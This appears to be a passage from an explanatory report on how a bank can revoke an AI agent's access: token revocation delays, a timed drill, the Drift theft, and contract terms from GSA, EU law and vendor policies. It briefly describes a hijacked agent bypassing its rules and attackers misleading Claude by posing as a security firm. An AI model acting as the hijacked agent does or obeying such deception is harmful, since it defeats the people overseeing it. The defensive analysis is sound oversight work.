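| What to withdraw | Example at the bank | Usual method | What can survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Staff accounts** | The customer records manager's login | Disable it in the staff directory | Separate accounts on systems outside the directory |
| **API keys** | The key the agent presents to the vendor's model | Delete it in the vendor's console | A second key that somebody created for testing |
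| **Access and refresh tokens** | The agent's permission to write to the database | Revoke both with the issuer | Access tokens that the database accepts until they expire |
| **Running sessions** | A database connection the agent opened at 09:50 | Close it on the server | Connections that the server checked only when they opened |
| **Delegated rights** | A helper agent that reads attachments for the mail agent | Revoke the helper's tokens too | Rights the helper has passed on |
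| **Vendor support access** | A support engineer's view of stored emails | Withdraw approval, or ask the vendor | The subcontractor's own accounts |

The bank can withdraw one agent's access without affecting other users or agents only if that agent has its own credentials. NIST's August 2026 blog post *Back to the Future* describes people giving agents their personal or company credentials as common. If the mail agent used the records manager's login, the bank couldn't cut off the agent without locking out the manager. If five agents shared one key, deleting it would cut off all five, so an administrator who suspected only one would probably hesitate.

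### What happens when the bank revokes a token

OAuth 2.0 is a widely used standard for giving a program limited access to a service without sharing a password. An issuer gives the mail agent a short-lived access token, which the agent presents to the database. The issuer also gives the agent a longer-lived refresh token, which the agent uses to get new access tokens.

*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) describes the standard way to cancel these tokens. The program sends the token and its own credentials to the issuer, which checks that the token belongs to that program and then invalidates it. Under the standard, this should take effect immediately, but the change may reach some servers later than others.

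The standard requires issuers to support revoking refresh tokens but only recommends that they support revoking access tokens. If the bank revokes a refresh token, an issuer that can also revoke access tokens should cancel those based on the same grant. If the bank revokes an access token, the issuer may cancel the refresh token but doesn't have to. So if an administrator revokes only the access token, the agent might be able to use the refresh token to get a new one immediately.

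The issuer's reply is also weak evidence that a token has been revoked. The issuer returns the same success code whether it has revoked a valid token or received an invalid one, because the submitted token is unusable in either case. If an administrator pasted the token with a character missing, the issuer could report success while the real token stayed valid.

"OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation" (Lodderstedt et al.) is meant for ordinary events, such as a user logging out or uninstalling an application, and states that it isn't generally intended to counter token theft. A revocation request must include the token and come from the program it was issued to. A security team that knows of a theft but doesn't have the token would need another method, such as the issuer's administration console.

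Whether the database detects a revocation depends on the kind of access token. A self-contained token carries its permissions, its expiry time and the issuer's signature, so the database can check it without contacting another system. The database will keep accepting a revoked token until it expires, unless the issuer has a separate way to notify it. The other kind of token only refers to a record at the issuer, which the database has to look up.

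*OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015) standardised this lookup. The database sends the token to the issuer, which reports whether the token is active. The database may cache the response to reduce traffic, but Richer warns that a revoked token can still work during that time. Sensitive systems can turn caching off.

The Shared Signals Framework, an OpenID standard finalized in September 2025, has the issuer notify the database instead. The two set up a stream of signed messages. When the bank ends the agent's session, the issuer sends a message identifying the agent and the event. The database checks the signature and then has to close the agent's connections and refuse its remaining tokens. Either side can use a test message to check that the stream works, but delivery doesn't prove that the database acted on a message.

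Microsoft uses a similar approach, continuous access evaluation, in its cloud services. The goal is near-instant revocation, but Microsoft warns in its documentation that an event may take up to 15 minutes to spread. If the administrator needed five minutes to act first, the total could reach 20 minutes and exceed the bank's limit.

### The delay in requests

The mail agent normally handles two emails a minute, but an attacker who has hijacked it can send requests without waiting for emails to arrive. Suppose the attacker has bypassed the rule about the sender's own record and sends the database one request a second. Each request falsifies a record, which costs $10 to repair. The number of harmful requests is then the request rate multiplied by how long the database keeps accepting the agent's requests.

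The bank cut its stored permissions to ten minutes, but many services issue access tokens that last an hour.

| How the database checks the agent | Longest delay after the issuer revokes | Requests accepted | Repair cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Self-contained token lasting 60 minutes** | 60 minutes | 3,600 | $36,000 |
| **Self-contained token lasting 10 minutes** | 10 minutes | 600 | $6,000 |
| **Asks the issuer every 5 minutes** | 5 minutes | 300 | $3,000 |
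| **Asks the issuer at every request** | Probably seconds | A few | Tens of dollars |
| **Any of these, if a refresh token survives** | No limit | No limit | Up to $2 million for all 200,000 records |

These figures are worst cases. If the revocation comes at a random moment in the life of a 60-minute token, the average is 1,800 requests. But the administrator's five minutes add 300 requests to each of the first four rows, so once the database checks with the issuer on every request, most of the remaining delay comes from the administrator.

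Asking at every request also puts more load on the issuer. If the agent normally makes one request per email, the database would query the issuer 960 times in an eight-hour day, compared with 96 if it asked every five minutes. As with NVIDIA's attestation service, an outage at the issuer would stop the agent unless the bank let it continue unchecked.

A surviving refresh token matters far more than any of these settings. At one request a second, an attacker would need about 56 hours to reach all 200,000 records. An attack starting at 18:00 on Friday would finish before 02:00 on Monday, quite possibly before anyone at the bank checked.

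The bank can also limit how many changes the agent can make per minute. With a limit of ten, still five times the normal pace, a 60-minute token would allow 600 changes instead of 3,600. NIST recommends tying each token to a private key that the program must prove it holds, so a thief who copied only the token couldn't use it. This wouldn't stop someone who had hijacked the agent, because the agent holds the key.

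### Agents that pass on their rights

Delegation can extend the delay. Suppose the mail agent passes work to a helper, which passes some of it to a third agent, and each receives a self-contained token that lasts ten minutes. If the service that issues the next token checks only the signature on the previous one, the mail agent could obtain a token for the helper seconds before its own expires. The helper could do the same for the third agent, and the chain could keep working for almost 30 minutes after the bank revoked the mail agent. Checking for revocation before issuing each token would prevent this.

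NIST is still working out what to recommend for agents. In February, Booth and colleagues asked the public how organisations should revoke agents' keys and handle authority an agent exercises on somebody's behalf. They suggested that SCIM, a standard for creating and removing accounts across many systems, might help revoke an agent's identity everywhere. The initial project does not cover agents from untrusted outside sources.

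The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). The NCCoE, the NIST centre responsible, offers a summary of the comments and invites more on its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. A second blog post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), followed in October, but the demonstration was still only planned in November.

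The OpenID Foundation (2026) told NIST in March that people and agents expect detailed answers from identity systems that are "still maturing". The bank doesn't have to wait for a finished guide, though, because standards for short-lived tokens and introspection already exist. It lacks evidence of how well they work together across its own systems and its vendor's.

### The Drift theft of 2025

In August 2025, a thief took data from companies that had connected Drift, an AI chat agent that answers visitors on company websites, to their systems. The thief used tokens that Drift held for these connections. Drift belongs to Salesloft, a sales software firm with more than 5,000 customers. Many had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they keep customer records.

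| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| **March to June** | An intruder has access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a code-hosting service |
| **8 to 18 August** | The thief exports data from customers' Salesforce systems |
| **9 August** | The thief uses other Drift tokens to read email in a few Google Workspace accounts |
| **20 August** | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke Drift's Salesforce tokens |
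| **26 August** | Google publishes an account of the theft |
| **28 August** | Google confirms the theft of the email tokens; Salesforce blocks Drift from its platforms |

The Record reported that the intruder downloaded material from the GitHub account, set up automated workflows and added a guest user. Changing the password of the account the intruder used would not by itself have removed the guest. The intruder later reached Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens there, according to a Salesloft statement quoted by CyberScoop. Salesloft had not explained how the intruder got into GitHub.

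Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, give most of the August dates. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked both the access and the refresh tokens, so they avoided the mistake that removes the limit in the bank's calculation. The researchers report no use of the Salesforce tokens after that, but the last theft they date was on 18 August, so the thief may already have finished.

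The larger problem was that the first revocation covered too little. Salesloft initially indicated that customers who hadn't connected Drift to Salesforce were unaffected. But Drift could connect to 58 outside tools, CyberScoop reported, and the thief also had tokens for services such as Slack, Microsoft Azure and OpenAI. Google revoked the stolen email tokens after it confirmed the theft on 28 August, 19 days after the thief used them and eight days after the Salesforce revocation.

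The software company Elastic checked its own systems without being notified that it was affected. It found that its Salesforce data was untouched but one email account was exposed through Drift's email connection. Elastic would have missed this exposure if it had checked only Salesforce.

Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. That figure doesn't show how many thefts were confirmed or how much data each organisation lost.

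In a notice on 20 August, Salesloft asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce, which would cancel the old tokens, but gave no indication that anyone had stolen them, according to Krebs on Security (2025). Customers who did so would have had little reason to look for stolen data until Google published its account six days later.

The Drift case supports the critics on a narrower point, that a successful revocation in one system can make people think they have dealt with the whole problem. It doesn't show that token revocation fails. If the bank had used Drift, it would have needed its own list of every connection and the ability to cancel each one from its own side.

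### Keys that stay valid after a leak

Most leaked credentials get much less attention than Drift's. GitGuardian, which sells software for finding leaked credentials, reported in 2025 that 70% of the valid secrets it had detected in public code in 2022 still worked. The figure covers many kinds of passwords and keys, so it isn't an estimate for AI keys alone. GitGuardian has a commercial interest in alarming numbers, but anyone who holds a leaked key can test whether it works.

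Individual cases show that AI keys, too, can keep working for months after they leak. In May 2025, Brian Krebs reported that an employee of xAI, which develops the Grok models, had published a key that gave access to at least 60 private or specially trained models. GitGuardian had warned the employee on 2 March, but the key still worked on 30 April, 59 days later. The LiteLLM key described earlier was public from May 2026, and attackers used it in October. In both cases, somebody at the company had been warned or had noticed the leak but hadn't revoked the key. Both cases became news, so they don't show how long a typical leaked AI key keeps working.

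Many companies appear to lack a formal process for removing and revoking API keys. In a 2024 Cloud Security Alliance survey of 818 IT and security professionals, only 20% reported having one. Astrix Security, which sells software for managing machine credentials, paid for the survey. The survey asked about API keys in general, not agents, although many agents log in with such keys.

The question was also about whether a process existed. A company may have a formal process and never have checked that it works, and a small firm without one may still delete old keys promptly. The survey is therefore weak evidence of how long revocation takes, and surveys about agents would have the same weakness unless respondents reported measured times.

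### A revocation drill

The bank can measure its own revocation delay in a morning. It starts by listing every credential the mail agent has or could obtain, and every system that accepts each one. Token issuers' records, the account lists on connected systems and a month of login records are better sources for this list than the agent's documentation, which is unlikely to include forgotten keys.

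Saul (2026), who leads the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, recommends a similar catalogue of roles, keys, service accounts and delegation tokens. He also wants organisations to work out before an incident what they can isolate without breaking production, and what the consequences of doing nothing would be.

The drill has to use the live system, because a test copy may have different token lifetimes and won't involve the vendor's real support staff. To limit the risk, the bank holds the drill on a quiet Wednesday and caps it at one hour. A tester's script uses the agent's real credentials but reads and writes only 20 customer records invented for the drill. One manager watches the inbox and can call off the drill if an urgent email waits more than ten minutes.

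Before the drill, the tester confirms that every credential works on every path, because a later refusal might otherwise mean only that the script was faulty. At 10:00 the security officer orders the revocation without having warned the administrator who will carry it out. The script tries the old credentials once a second on each path and records the last success.

| Path tried with the old credential | Last success after the order | Reason |
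|---|---|---|
| **Access token at the database** | 14 minutes | The administrator took five minutes, and the token took nine more to expire |
| **Key for the vendor's model** | 6 minutes | The administrator deleted it after revoking the token |
| **Refresh token at the issuer** | Still working after 60 minutes | The administrator revoked only the access token |
| **Open database connection** | 38 minutes | The database had checked the token only when the connection opened |
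| **Helper agent for attachments** | 22 minutes | The helper had its own token |
| **Vendor support session** | 55 minutes | The subcontractor closed it only after a phone call |

If the bank had tested only the first two paths, it would have reported that it met its 15-minute limit. The refresh token alone was enough to make it miss that limit. The bank also does not directly control the vendor support session, and the contract determines whether it has a right to suspend it.

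Backups need a separate test. The bank restores last week's copy of the database and staff directory to an isolated machine and tries the revoked account there. The account will probably work because the backup is older than the revocation, so restoring systems after a real disaster could let the agent back in. The bank can prevent this by storing its list of revocations separately and applying it before reconnecting anything.

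The bank also has to keep serving customers while the agent is off. About 120 emails arrive in an hour. If 5% report a lost card or suspected fraud, staff have to find and handle six urgent messages. A bank that can't do this will be reluctant to switch off the agent in a real emergency, which could delay revocation more than any token setting.

At the end of the hour, the bank issues new credentials instead of reactivating the old ones, then checks that the new ones work and the old ones still fail. NIST, NSA and CISA also recommend verifying and strengthening containment before an agent resumes work. The bank records each time and its cause, fixes the faults and repeats the failed parts of the drill. A second drill at night or during a holiday would show whether the first result depended on all staff being available.

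A drill on a live system could cause the outage it is meant to prevent, especially the first time, and some managers will object to it for that reason. The bank could begin by revoking the access of a spare agent that has the same kinds of access but no customers. This would catch many faults, though probably not the difficulty of handling urgent emails by hand. If a manager considers an hour without the agent on a quiet Wednesday too dangerous, that suggests the bank relies on it heavily.

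### Checking every credential or a sample

A drill follows one agent closely, but the bank may revoke hundreds of credentials in a quarter, and software could test them all. If the bank had revoked 400 credentials and 12 systems might accept each one, the software would make 4,800 attempts, which would take 80 minutes at one per second. If four of the 400 still worked, this check should find all four, whereas a random sample of 59 would miss all four about 53% of the time.

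The full check is usually better for this purpose, but it creates a risk because the software needs a copy of each old credential, so the bank would be storing in one place the credentials it no longer wants anyone to have. The bank should encrypt them, let only the checking software read them, and delete each one after it has failed everywhere for a set period. It also has to tell its monitoring staff about the checks, so that they don't chase false alarms or learn to ignore failed logins from old accounts.

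An overnight check would also miss some of the faults the drill found. By the time it ran, a 60-minute token would have expired, the open connection would probably have closed, and the vendor would have ended its support session. The check would show that access had stopped by midnight, but not that it had continued for 55 minutes. The bank could run the full check every night and use timed drills on fewer agents, starting with those that could do the most damage.

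Neither method tests credentials missing from the list. To measure how often the bank misses such credentials, a separate team could create some harmless keys without registering them, as a careless engineer might, and have the bank search for them. If the search found 17 of 20, the bank's list would be useful but clearly incomplete.

### Copies that nobody can revoke

Revocation works by making a service refuse further requests, so it can't affect a copy that no longer depends on the service. In the Drift theft, for example, cancelling the tokens had no effect on the customer records the thief had already exported.

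Some of the copied data could still be revoked. Larsen and colleagues found that the thief searched the data for credentials, including passwords, Amazon cloud keys and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Companies could make these useless by changing them, provided they knew which ones were in the stolen files. They could not revoke a customer's name or the text of a complaint. The bank can limit such losses only in advance, by keeping passwords out of its emails and customer notes and deleting messages it no longer needs.

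A developer that offers a model through an online service can close a customer's account, but that doesn't disable downloaded weights that the customer runs on its own machines. The developer may withdraw the licence or stop publishing updates, and a company that follows the law might then delete its copy, but somebody who intends to misuse the model has no reason to.

On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese models with downloadable weights. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, an article in The Record, describes its findings. Companies choose these models because they are cheap, effective and easy to customise. The report's examples of such companies include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor.

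The chairs call this a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They recommend keeping the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and developing American open models as an alternative. Their report is a political document written to support a policy, so its estimate of how long removal would take isn't a measurement, but there are good technical reasons to expect removal to be slow.

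A company can search its machines for the hash of the original model file, but the hash changes when somebody fine-tunes or compresses the model. Staff would then have to rely on records of where each model came from, which may be missing. They would also have to find the model inside products bought from other firms. Before deleting it, they would need to test a replacement, rewrite prompts and perhaps repeat the fine-tuning.

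The same independence also protects the companies that use these models. The Chinese developer can't cut off a downloaded copy, raise its price or change it without notice. If the bank rented its model instead, the vendor could do all three, subject to the contract. A buyer therefore has to weigh the difficulty of removing a downloaded model against the risk that a vendor will withdraw a rented one.

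The bank would still control what a downloaded model could reach. If it ran such a model behind the mail agent and stopped trusting the model, it could revoke the agent's access to the database and inbox, just as it would with a rented model. It could also practise replacing the model by running another one on a day's emails and measuring how much worse the results were. This would show how long the bank needed to stop depending on its own copy, though it wouldn't recall anyone else's.

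### What would settle the dispute

A fairly simple study could test whether organisations that pass an assessment of their written revocation procedures can revoke access in practice. Outside testers could recruit 100 organisations that had recently passed and ask each to state its maximum delay. They would then run an unannounced drill at each one, using the same list of access paths and a few unregistered keys. If 95 organisations met their own limits on every path, assessors could reasonably rely on documents most of the time. If only 60 did, passing an assessment without a timed test would be weak evidence that an organisation can revoke access within its stated limit.

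A year later, the testers could repeat the drill at half of the organisations and compare the results with those from the other half, which would be having their first test since the start. This would help show whether practice makes revocation faster or only makes people better at a familiar exercise. The testers should report the time for the slowest path as well as the average.

NIST's planned project could provide narrower evidence sooner. Booth and colleagues propose to build example systems in a laboratory from commercial products. For each combination of products, the project could publish how long after a revocation the last request succeeded, including requests by helper agents. The bank could use those figures to choose products and set realistic limits. It would still need its own drill to find out whether the administrator remembers to revoke the refresh token.

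## Whether contracts can control vendors and operators

During the bank's revocation drill, a support engineer's session stayed open for 55 minutes, until the vendor's subcontractor closed it after a phone call. The bank couldn't close the session itself and had no contract with the subcontractor, so it had to rely on what its vendor had promised and on what the subcontractor had promised the vendor.

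Buyers argue that a contract is the only influence they have over a firm whose machines and staff they can't inspect. Vendors answer that they can't meet some of the terms buyers want, because they depend on model developers and open-source projects that have signed no contract. Critics of both make the more basic objection that promising to keep intruders out doesn't prevent a break-in.

In 2026 the US General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for much of the federal government, tried to write standard terms for AI. Few customers have more bargaining power, so a regional bank will probably struggle to get terms that GSA could not.

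### Three versions of one clause

The first draft of GSA's clause 552.239-7001, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (March 2026), gave the government a licence to use a contractor's AI for "any lawful Government purpose". It also prohibited foreign AI components and barred systems from refusing a request because of the vendor's "discretionary policies".

In June, GSA published a revised draft for public comment, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026). At the end of September it issued the final text as a class deviation, which lets GSA depart from its own purchasing regulations before formal rulemaking. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reported that contracting officers could use the clause immediately and add it to existing contracts at their discretion. It became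 mandatory for new contracts on 19 October.

The law firm Holland & Knight compared the first two versions in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026). The technology writer Zava examined the final version from a private buyer's point of view in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (2026).

| | March draft | June draft | Final text |
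|---|---|---|---|
| **Scope** | AI systems of every kind | Language models, unless incidental or part of a common product | Purchases in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data |
| **Duties down the supply chain** | The contractor answers for its service providers | Four flow-down clauses, one for each role | Flow-down to subcontractors that do AI work and handle government data |
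| **Logs** | Record and justify any human access to the data | Track processing without capturing the data itself | Summarise an agent's recorded actions and show access by human reviewers |
| **Deletion at the end** | Delete everything and certify it in writing | The same | Delete everything and document it in writing |
| **Suspension by the government** | Until the contractor fixes performance problems | The same | At any time |
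| **Contractor's share of decommissioning costs** | All reasonable costs | Up to a percentage that the contracting officer fills in | Up to 25% of the affected order |

The deletion requirement survived almost unchanged. Zava notes that it covers fine-tuned weights, embeddings (lists of numbers that represent text for searching), caches, backups and derivatives. A contractor therefore can't comply by deleting only the files the agency uploaded. "Documentation" may be weaker than "certification", because certification requires someone to vouch for the result.

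Neither Will nor Zava reports whether contractors must still keep government data out of logs, as the June rule required. The final clause does require a summary of an agent's intermediate actions, the sources it retrieved and any access by human reviewers, so far as the system records them. The government must be able to retrieve the summary through a documented interface. The clause states that the summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning".

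### How the final clause works

If a federal agency bought a mail agent like the bank's, the clause would apply because the agency's letters would go into the model. If the contractor only used a chatbot to draft its own invoices, the clause would not be part of the contract. The law firm Wiley explains these limits in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026).

Where the clause applies, it overrides conflicting commercial terms, including those a user accepts by clicking a button or visiting a website. An employee therefore can't waive the agency's rights by accepting updated terms. But this precedence applies only between the government and its contractor. If the contractor resells another company's model, that company can still enforce its own terms by closing the contractor's account.

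Flow-down is meant to cover the rest of the chain. The contractor must impose the clause on subcontractors that design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor a language model and that handle government data. The contractor remains responsible to the government but need only make "best efforts" to vet these subcontractors. To show compliance, it uses the signed flow-down terms, the subcontractors' attestations and a record of its own checks.

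These are organisational attestations, like the ones the White House stopped requiring for government software in January. GSA's version is somewhat stronger because it accompanies an enforceable duty, but a contractor could still collect signed forms from five subcontractors without testing any of them.

The contractor must report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours. In a chain of companies, the total delay depends on when each company's deadline starts. Suppose the bank copied this term, and its vendor gave the support subcontractor a separate 72 hours. If the subcontractor found a breach early on Monday, the vendor might hear on Thursday and the bank on Sunday, after the agent had handled another 4,800 emails. If the subcontractor had to tell the bank directly within 72 hours, that number would fall to 2,880.

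Contractors have a separate deadline of seven calendar days to report changes that materially increase bias, weaken a model's guardrails or make its answers worse. The deadline runs from the day the contractor identifies the change, so a contractor that never tests for such changes may never have to report any. A contractor that takes three weeks to notice a change and then uses the full week to report it has complied, although an agent working at the bank's pace would have read 19,200 emails in the meantime.

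The government can suspend use of the model at any time. If it terminates an order for cause, the contractor owes at most 25% of the order's value towards decommissioning. On a $400,000 order, that is $100,000. If shutting the system down and moving the work elsewhere cost $150,000, the agency would pay the remaining $50,000.

### What industry asked for

The four flow-down clauses in the June draft drew the most practical complaints. A developer who publishes weights for anyone to download may not know that a contractor is using them, and has no reason to sign an American procurement clause. PSC (2026), a trade association of government contractors, called the clauses unworkable for developers of open-weight models. Bruce Andrews of Nvidia wrote that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship".

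GSA largely accepted this. The final definition of a subcontractor covers only firms that process, transmit or handle government data, which seems to leave out a developer whose weights run only on other companies' servers. GSA also stopped requiring contractors to pass on its foreign-control terms for fully open models, whose developers publish their code and training data along with the weights. The exception doesn't cover models with only their weights published, so a contractor that builds on such a model may still have to establish who controls it. The Coalition for Government Procurement's *Comments on proposed AI Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) had already objected that the origin of open-source models is very hard to verify.

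The same association, under the longer name Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, returned to the subject in August. Its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) objected that the clause departed from commercial practice and that the words "processed by" were ambiguous. The wording mattered because the June draft applied wherever a language model processed government data. GSA's final text lists the kinds of product it covers, such as chatbots and agents, but keeps the rule that the clause overrides commercial terms. Speakers at a public session in July had also objected to that rule, according to the law firm Alston & Bird.

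They also raised the treatment of logs and metadata. Vendors need technical records to bill customers and find faults, but a record that an agency sent 9,000 prompts about one company in a week could reveal an investigation even if it quoted none of the prompts. The final clause excludes technical system information from the data the government owns. It separately defines "government usage context" as records that exist because the government used the model and that reveal how the government works. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar at George Washington University, had proposed a similar test.

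GSA also eased the liability terms for contractors. The March draft put no limit on decommissioning costs. By June, GSA had added a cap, a carve-out for trade secrets, and written notice with a chance to fix the problem before termination (Crowell & Moring, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, 2026). Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia still had major objections, including that the clause might exclude open-source AI (Will, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, 2026). Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw the rule altogether. PSC asked GSA to phase the clause in, but GSA made it mandatory three weeks after issuing it.

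Much of the public argument was about politics rather than security. Earlier drafts required "unbiased AI principles", but GSA removed most of the phrase. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) takes its title from Tillipman's reaction to that change. The Center for Democracy & Technology called the final text a significant improvement. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, still thought parts of it could keep technology companies out of government work.

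GSA mostly conceded terms that depended on companies its contractors don't control. It kept duties a contractor can carry out itself, such as giving notice and deleting data, and strengthened its own right to suspend. Vendors were therefore right that some terms can't be applied throughout a supply chain, but that was not a reason to drop the others. It is not yet known whether the remaining terms change anyone's behaviour, because the clause had been mandatory for less than seven weeks by early December.

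### What EU law puts in a bank's contracts

A regional bank has little power to dictate contract terms to the technology industry, but in the EU the law requires some of them. The Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires banks and other financial firms to include certain terms in their contracts with technology suppliers. A vendor that refuses those terms can't lawfully provide the service the bank needs, and every other bank in the EU would demand the same terms.

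Under Article 28, the bank remains fully responsible for its legal duties, whatever it outsources. It has to keep a register of its technology contracts, check suppliers before signing and decide in advance how often to audit them. Under Article 29, it must also consider whether it depends too heavily on one supplier, and whether a long chain of subcontractors would prevent it from monitoring the service.

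Article 30 requires every contract to specify where the supplier will process data, how the bank will get its data back and what help the supplier will give after an incident. Stricter terms apply only if the service supports a "critical or important" function, one whose failure would seriously harm the bank's finances, services or legal compliance. The mail agent might not qualify if it only corrected addresses, but it also receives reports of lost cards, so the bank would be wise to treat it as supporting an important function.

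If a vendor supports an important function, European law gives the bank, its regulator and any auditor the bank appoints unrestricted rights of access and inspection. A vendor may have 3,000 customers who all want to inspect it, so the law allows alternatives. If one customer's inspection would affect the rights of others, the parties can agree on another form of assurance, and banks can also pool their audits. GSA relies more on documents and on the right to run automated tests against the live system.

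The contract must also specify whether the supplier may subcontract important parts of the service, and on what conditions. More detailed rules from 2025 require the supplier to notify the bank of material changes to those arrangements, so that the bank can object and, if necessary, terminate the contract. These requirements are narrower than GSA's flow-down in that they concentrate on important services, but they give the bank a say before a new subcontractor starts work.

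The European rules on exit require more than GSA does. GSA's contractors must make reasonable efforts to let the government try a new model alongside the old one for 30 days before a major change, or 15 days before a minor one. A European bank needs a documented and tested plan for leaving its supplier, and a transition period during which the supplier keeps the service running.

The right to terminate still gives a bank little leverage if it has no other supplier to switch to. European supervisors can therefore oversee the most important suppliers directly. Their first list, published in November 2025, named 19 companies, including the largest cloud providers. A bank that rents its model through one of them benefits from that supervision without negotiating for it.

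### Rules that vendors impose on operators

The developer also sets rules for the bank. When the bank opened its account, it accepted the developer's usage policy, which forbids uses such as fraud and attacks on other people's computers. The bank has to make its own staff and customers follow these rules, so the policy works as a flow-down from the developer to everyone who uses the product.

Some policies also set rules for how operators run a permitted service. The version of Anthropic's policy that took effect in September 2025 treats consumer-facing financial advice and loan decisions as high-risk uses. For these uses, a qualified person must review the output before it reaches the customer, and the operator must disclose that it used AI. If the bank gave its mail agent the mortgage work without that review, the bank could breach its contract even if it met all its legal duties.

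A developer can enforce its policy much faster than the bank can enforce its own rights. When automated classifiers flag a pattern of requests, the developer can warn the customer, limit the account or suspend it within minutes. The bank would have to gather evidence, write to the vendor and perhaps go to court. A mistaken four-hour suspension would delay 480 emails. If 5% of them report lost cards or suspected fraud, about 24 would be urgent.

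Suspension works only on users the developer can see and identify. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to try to break into about thirty organisations and had succeeded in a few cases. The attackers had told the model that they worked for a legitimate security firm. Anthropic's usage policy prohibited such attacks but did not deter the group. Its investigators banned the accounts as they found them, which at least forced the attackers to start again.

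### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense began over a usage policy. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The department insisted on the right to use it for "all lawful purposes". Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) describes the ultimatum that followed and the order that federal agencies stop using Anthropic's products. Soon afterwards, GSA released its March draft, which includes a licence for any lawful purpose and a ban on refusals.

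The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant to protect military systems from untrustworthy suppliers. An ordinary customer that dislikes a vendor's terms can only switch vendors, but the Pentagon could also discourage its other contractors from using Anthropic.

Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts because the government had relied on two different laws. In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the September ruling still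 stood in mid-November.

The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. The same ability lets a developer enforce its usage policy, because it can stop an operator from misusing a model by changing the model or cutting off the operator's account. But the operator then depends on the developer's judgement in an emergency. A bank has a milder version of this problem if its vendor can suspend the mail agent without warning.

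Anthropic could not keep the Pentagon as a customer or prevent the designation after it refused to sign, but punishing the refusal did not get the company to accept the Pentagon's terms. Other parts of the government still wanted the product. Wilkinson (2026), in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*, reported that GSA expanded its own agreement with Anthropic on 27 October. Agencies got 40% off with no minimum purchase. Bargaining power evidently depended on which agency was buying and how easily it could do without Claude.

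The Pentagon will get more routine leverage if it finishes the contractor security rules that Congress ordered in section 1513. The bank has no comparable leverage and should expect to accept most of its vendor's usage policy as written.

### Mythos Preview and a contractor's environment

Developers have the same trouble controlling their own suppliers. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Later that month Bloomberg reported that a small group of unauthorised users had reached the model, helped by access that one of them had through work for an Anthropic contractor. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a third-party vendor's environment and had no evidence that its own systems were affected.

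The contractor's agreement presumably prohibited this, since few companies let a supplier's staff share access to an unreleased product. If so, the prohibition did not prevent the access. Technical safeguards might have, such as an account that could open only the models its owner needed, or an alert when somebody requested a model that the contractor had no reason to use.

The agreement may still have had value. A contract can give a developer the right to demand the contractor's logs, interview its staff and close the environment during an investigation. Without those rights, Anthropic would have depended on the contractor's goodwill. The public accounts don't establish which rights Anthropic had or how quickly it used them, so the case is better evidence about how well contracts prevent incidents than about how much they help in responding to them.

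### Six terms for the bank

Most of what the bank needs from its vendor fits on one page. The bank should avoid words such as "promptly" and "appropriate", which the two sides could argue about after an incident, and ask for evidence it can see during the contract.

| Term | Draft in outline | Evidence of compliance |
|---|---|---|
| **Model changes** | Give 30 days' notice before replacing a model, with both versions available throughout | The bank reaches both versions on the first day and runs its own test emails through them |
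| **Incident notice** | Tell the bank within 72 hours of the first discovery by anyone in the supply chain | The vendor and subcontractor rehearse a mock incident each year and record when each message arrived |
| **Subcontractors** | Name everyone who can reach the bank's data, give 30 days' notice of additions and impose these same terms on them | The bank receives the signed terms and compares the list of names with the access log |
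| **Logs and audit** | Record every time staff open stored emails, and admit an auditor acting for several banks | The monthly access report matches the bank's support tickets, and the auditor finds no unrecorded access |
| **Suspension** | End any support session within 15 minutes of the bank's request; warn the bank before suspending its account, except to stop serious harm | A timed drill ends with the old session refused, and the bank reaches a named person at night |
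| **Exit and deletion** | Return the data in a usable format, then delete every copy, including fine-tuned weights and caches | The bank loads the export into another system, and the auditor fails to restore a sample of deleted emails |

The first term is probably the easiest to get. According to Zava, Anthropic told developers on 30 September that one of its older models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, would retire on 30 November. That is 61 days' notice. A vendor that resells someone else's model may not be able to promise a date, and GSA had to accept this. When a third party retires a model, GSA's contractors need only pass on the news within five business days and make best efforts to provide the replacement once available. The bank can ask for the same terms, along with a copy of the developer's original notice.

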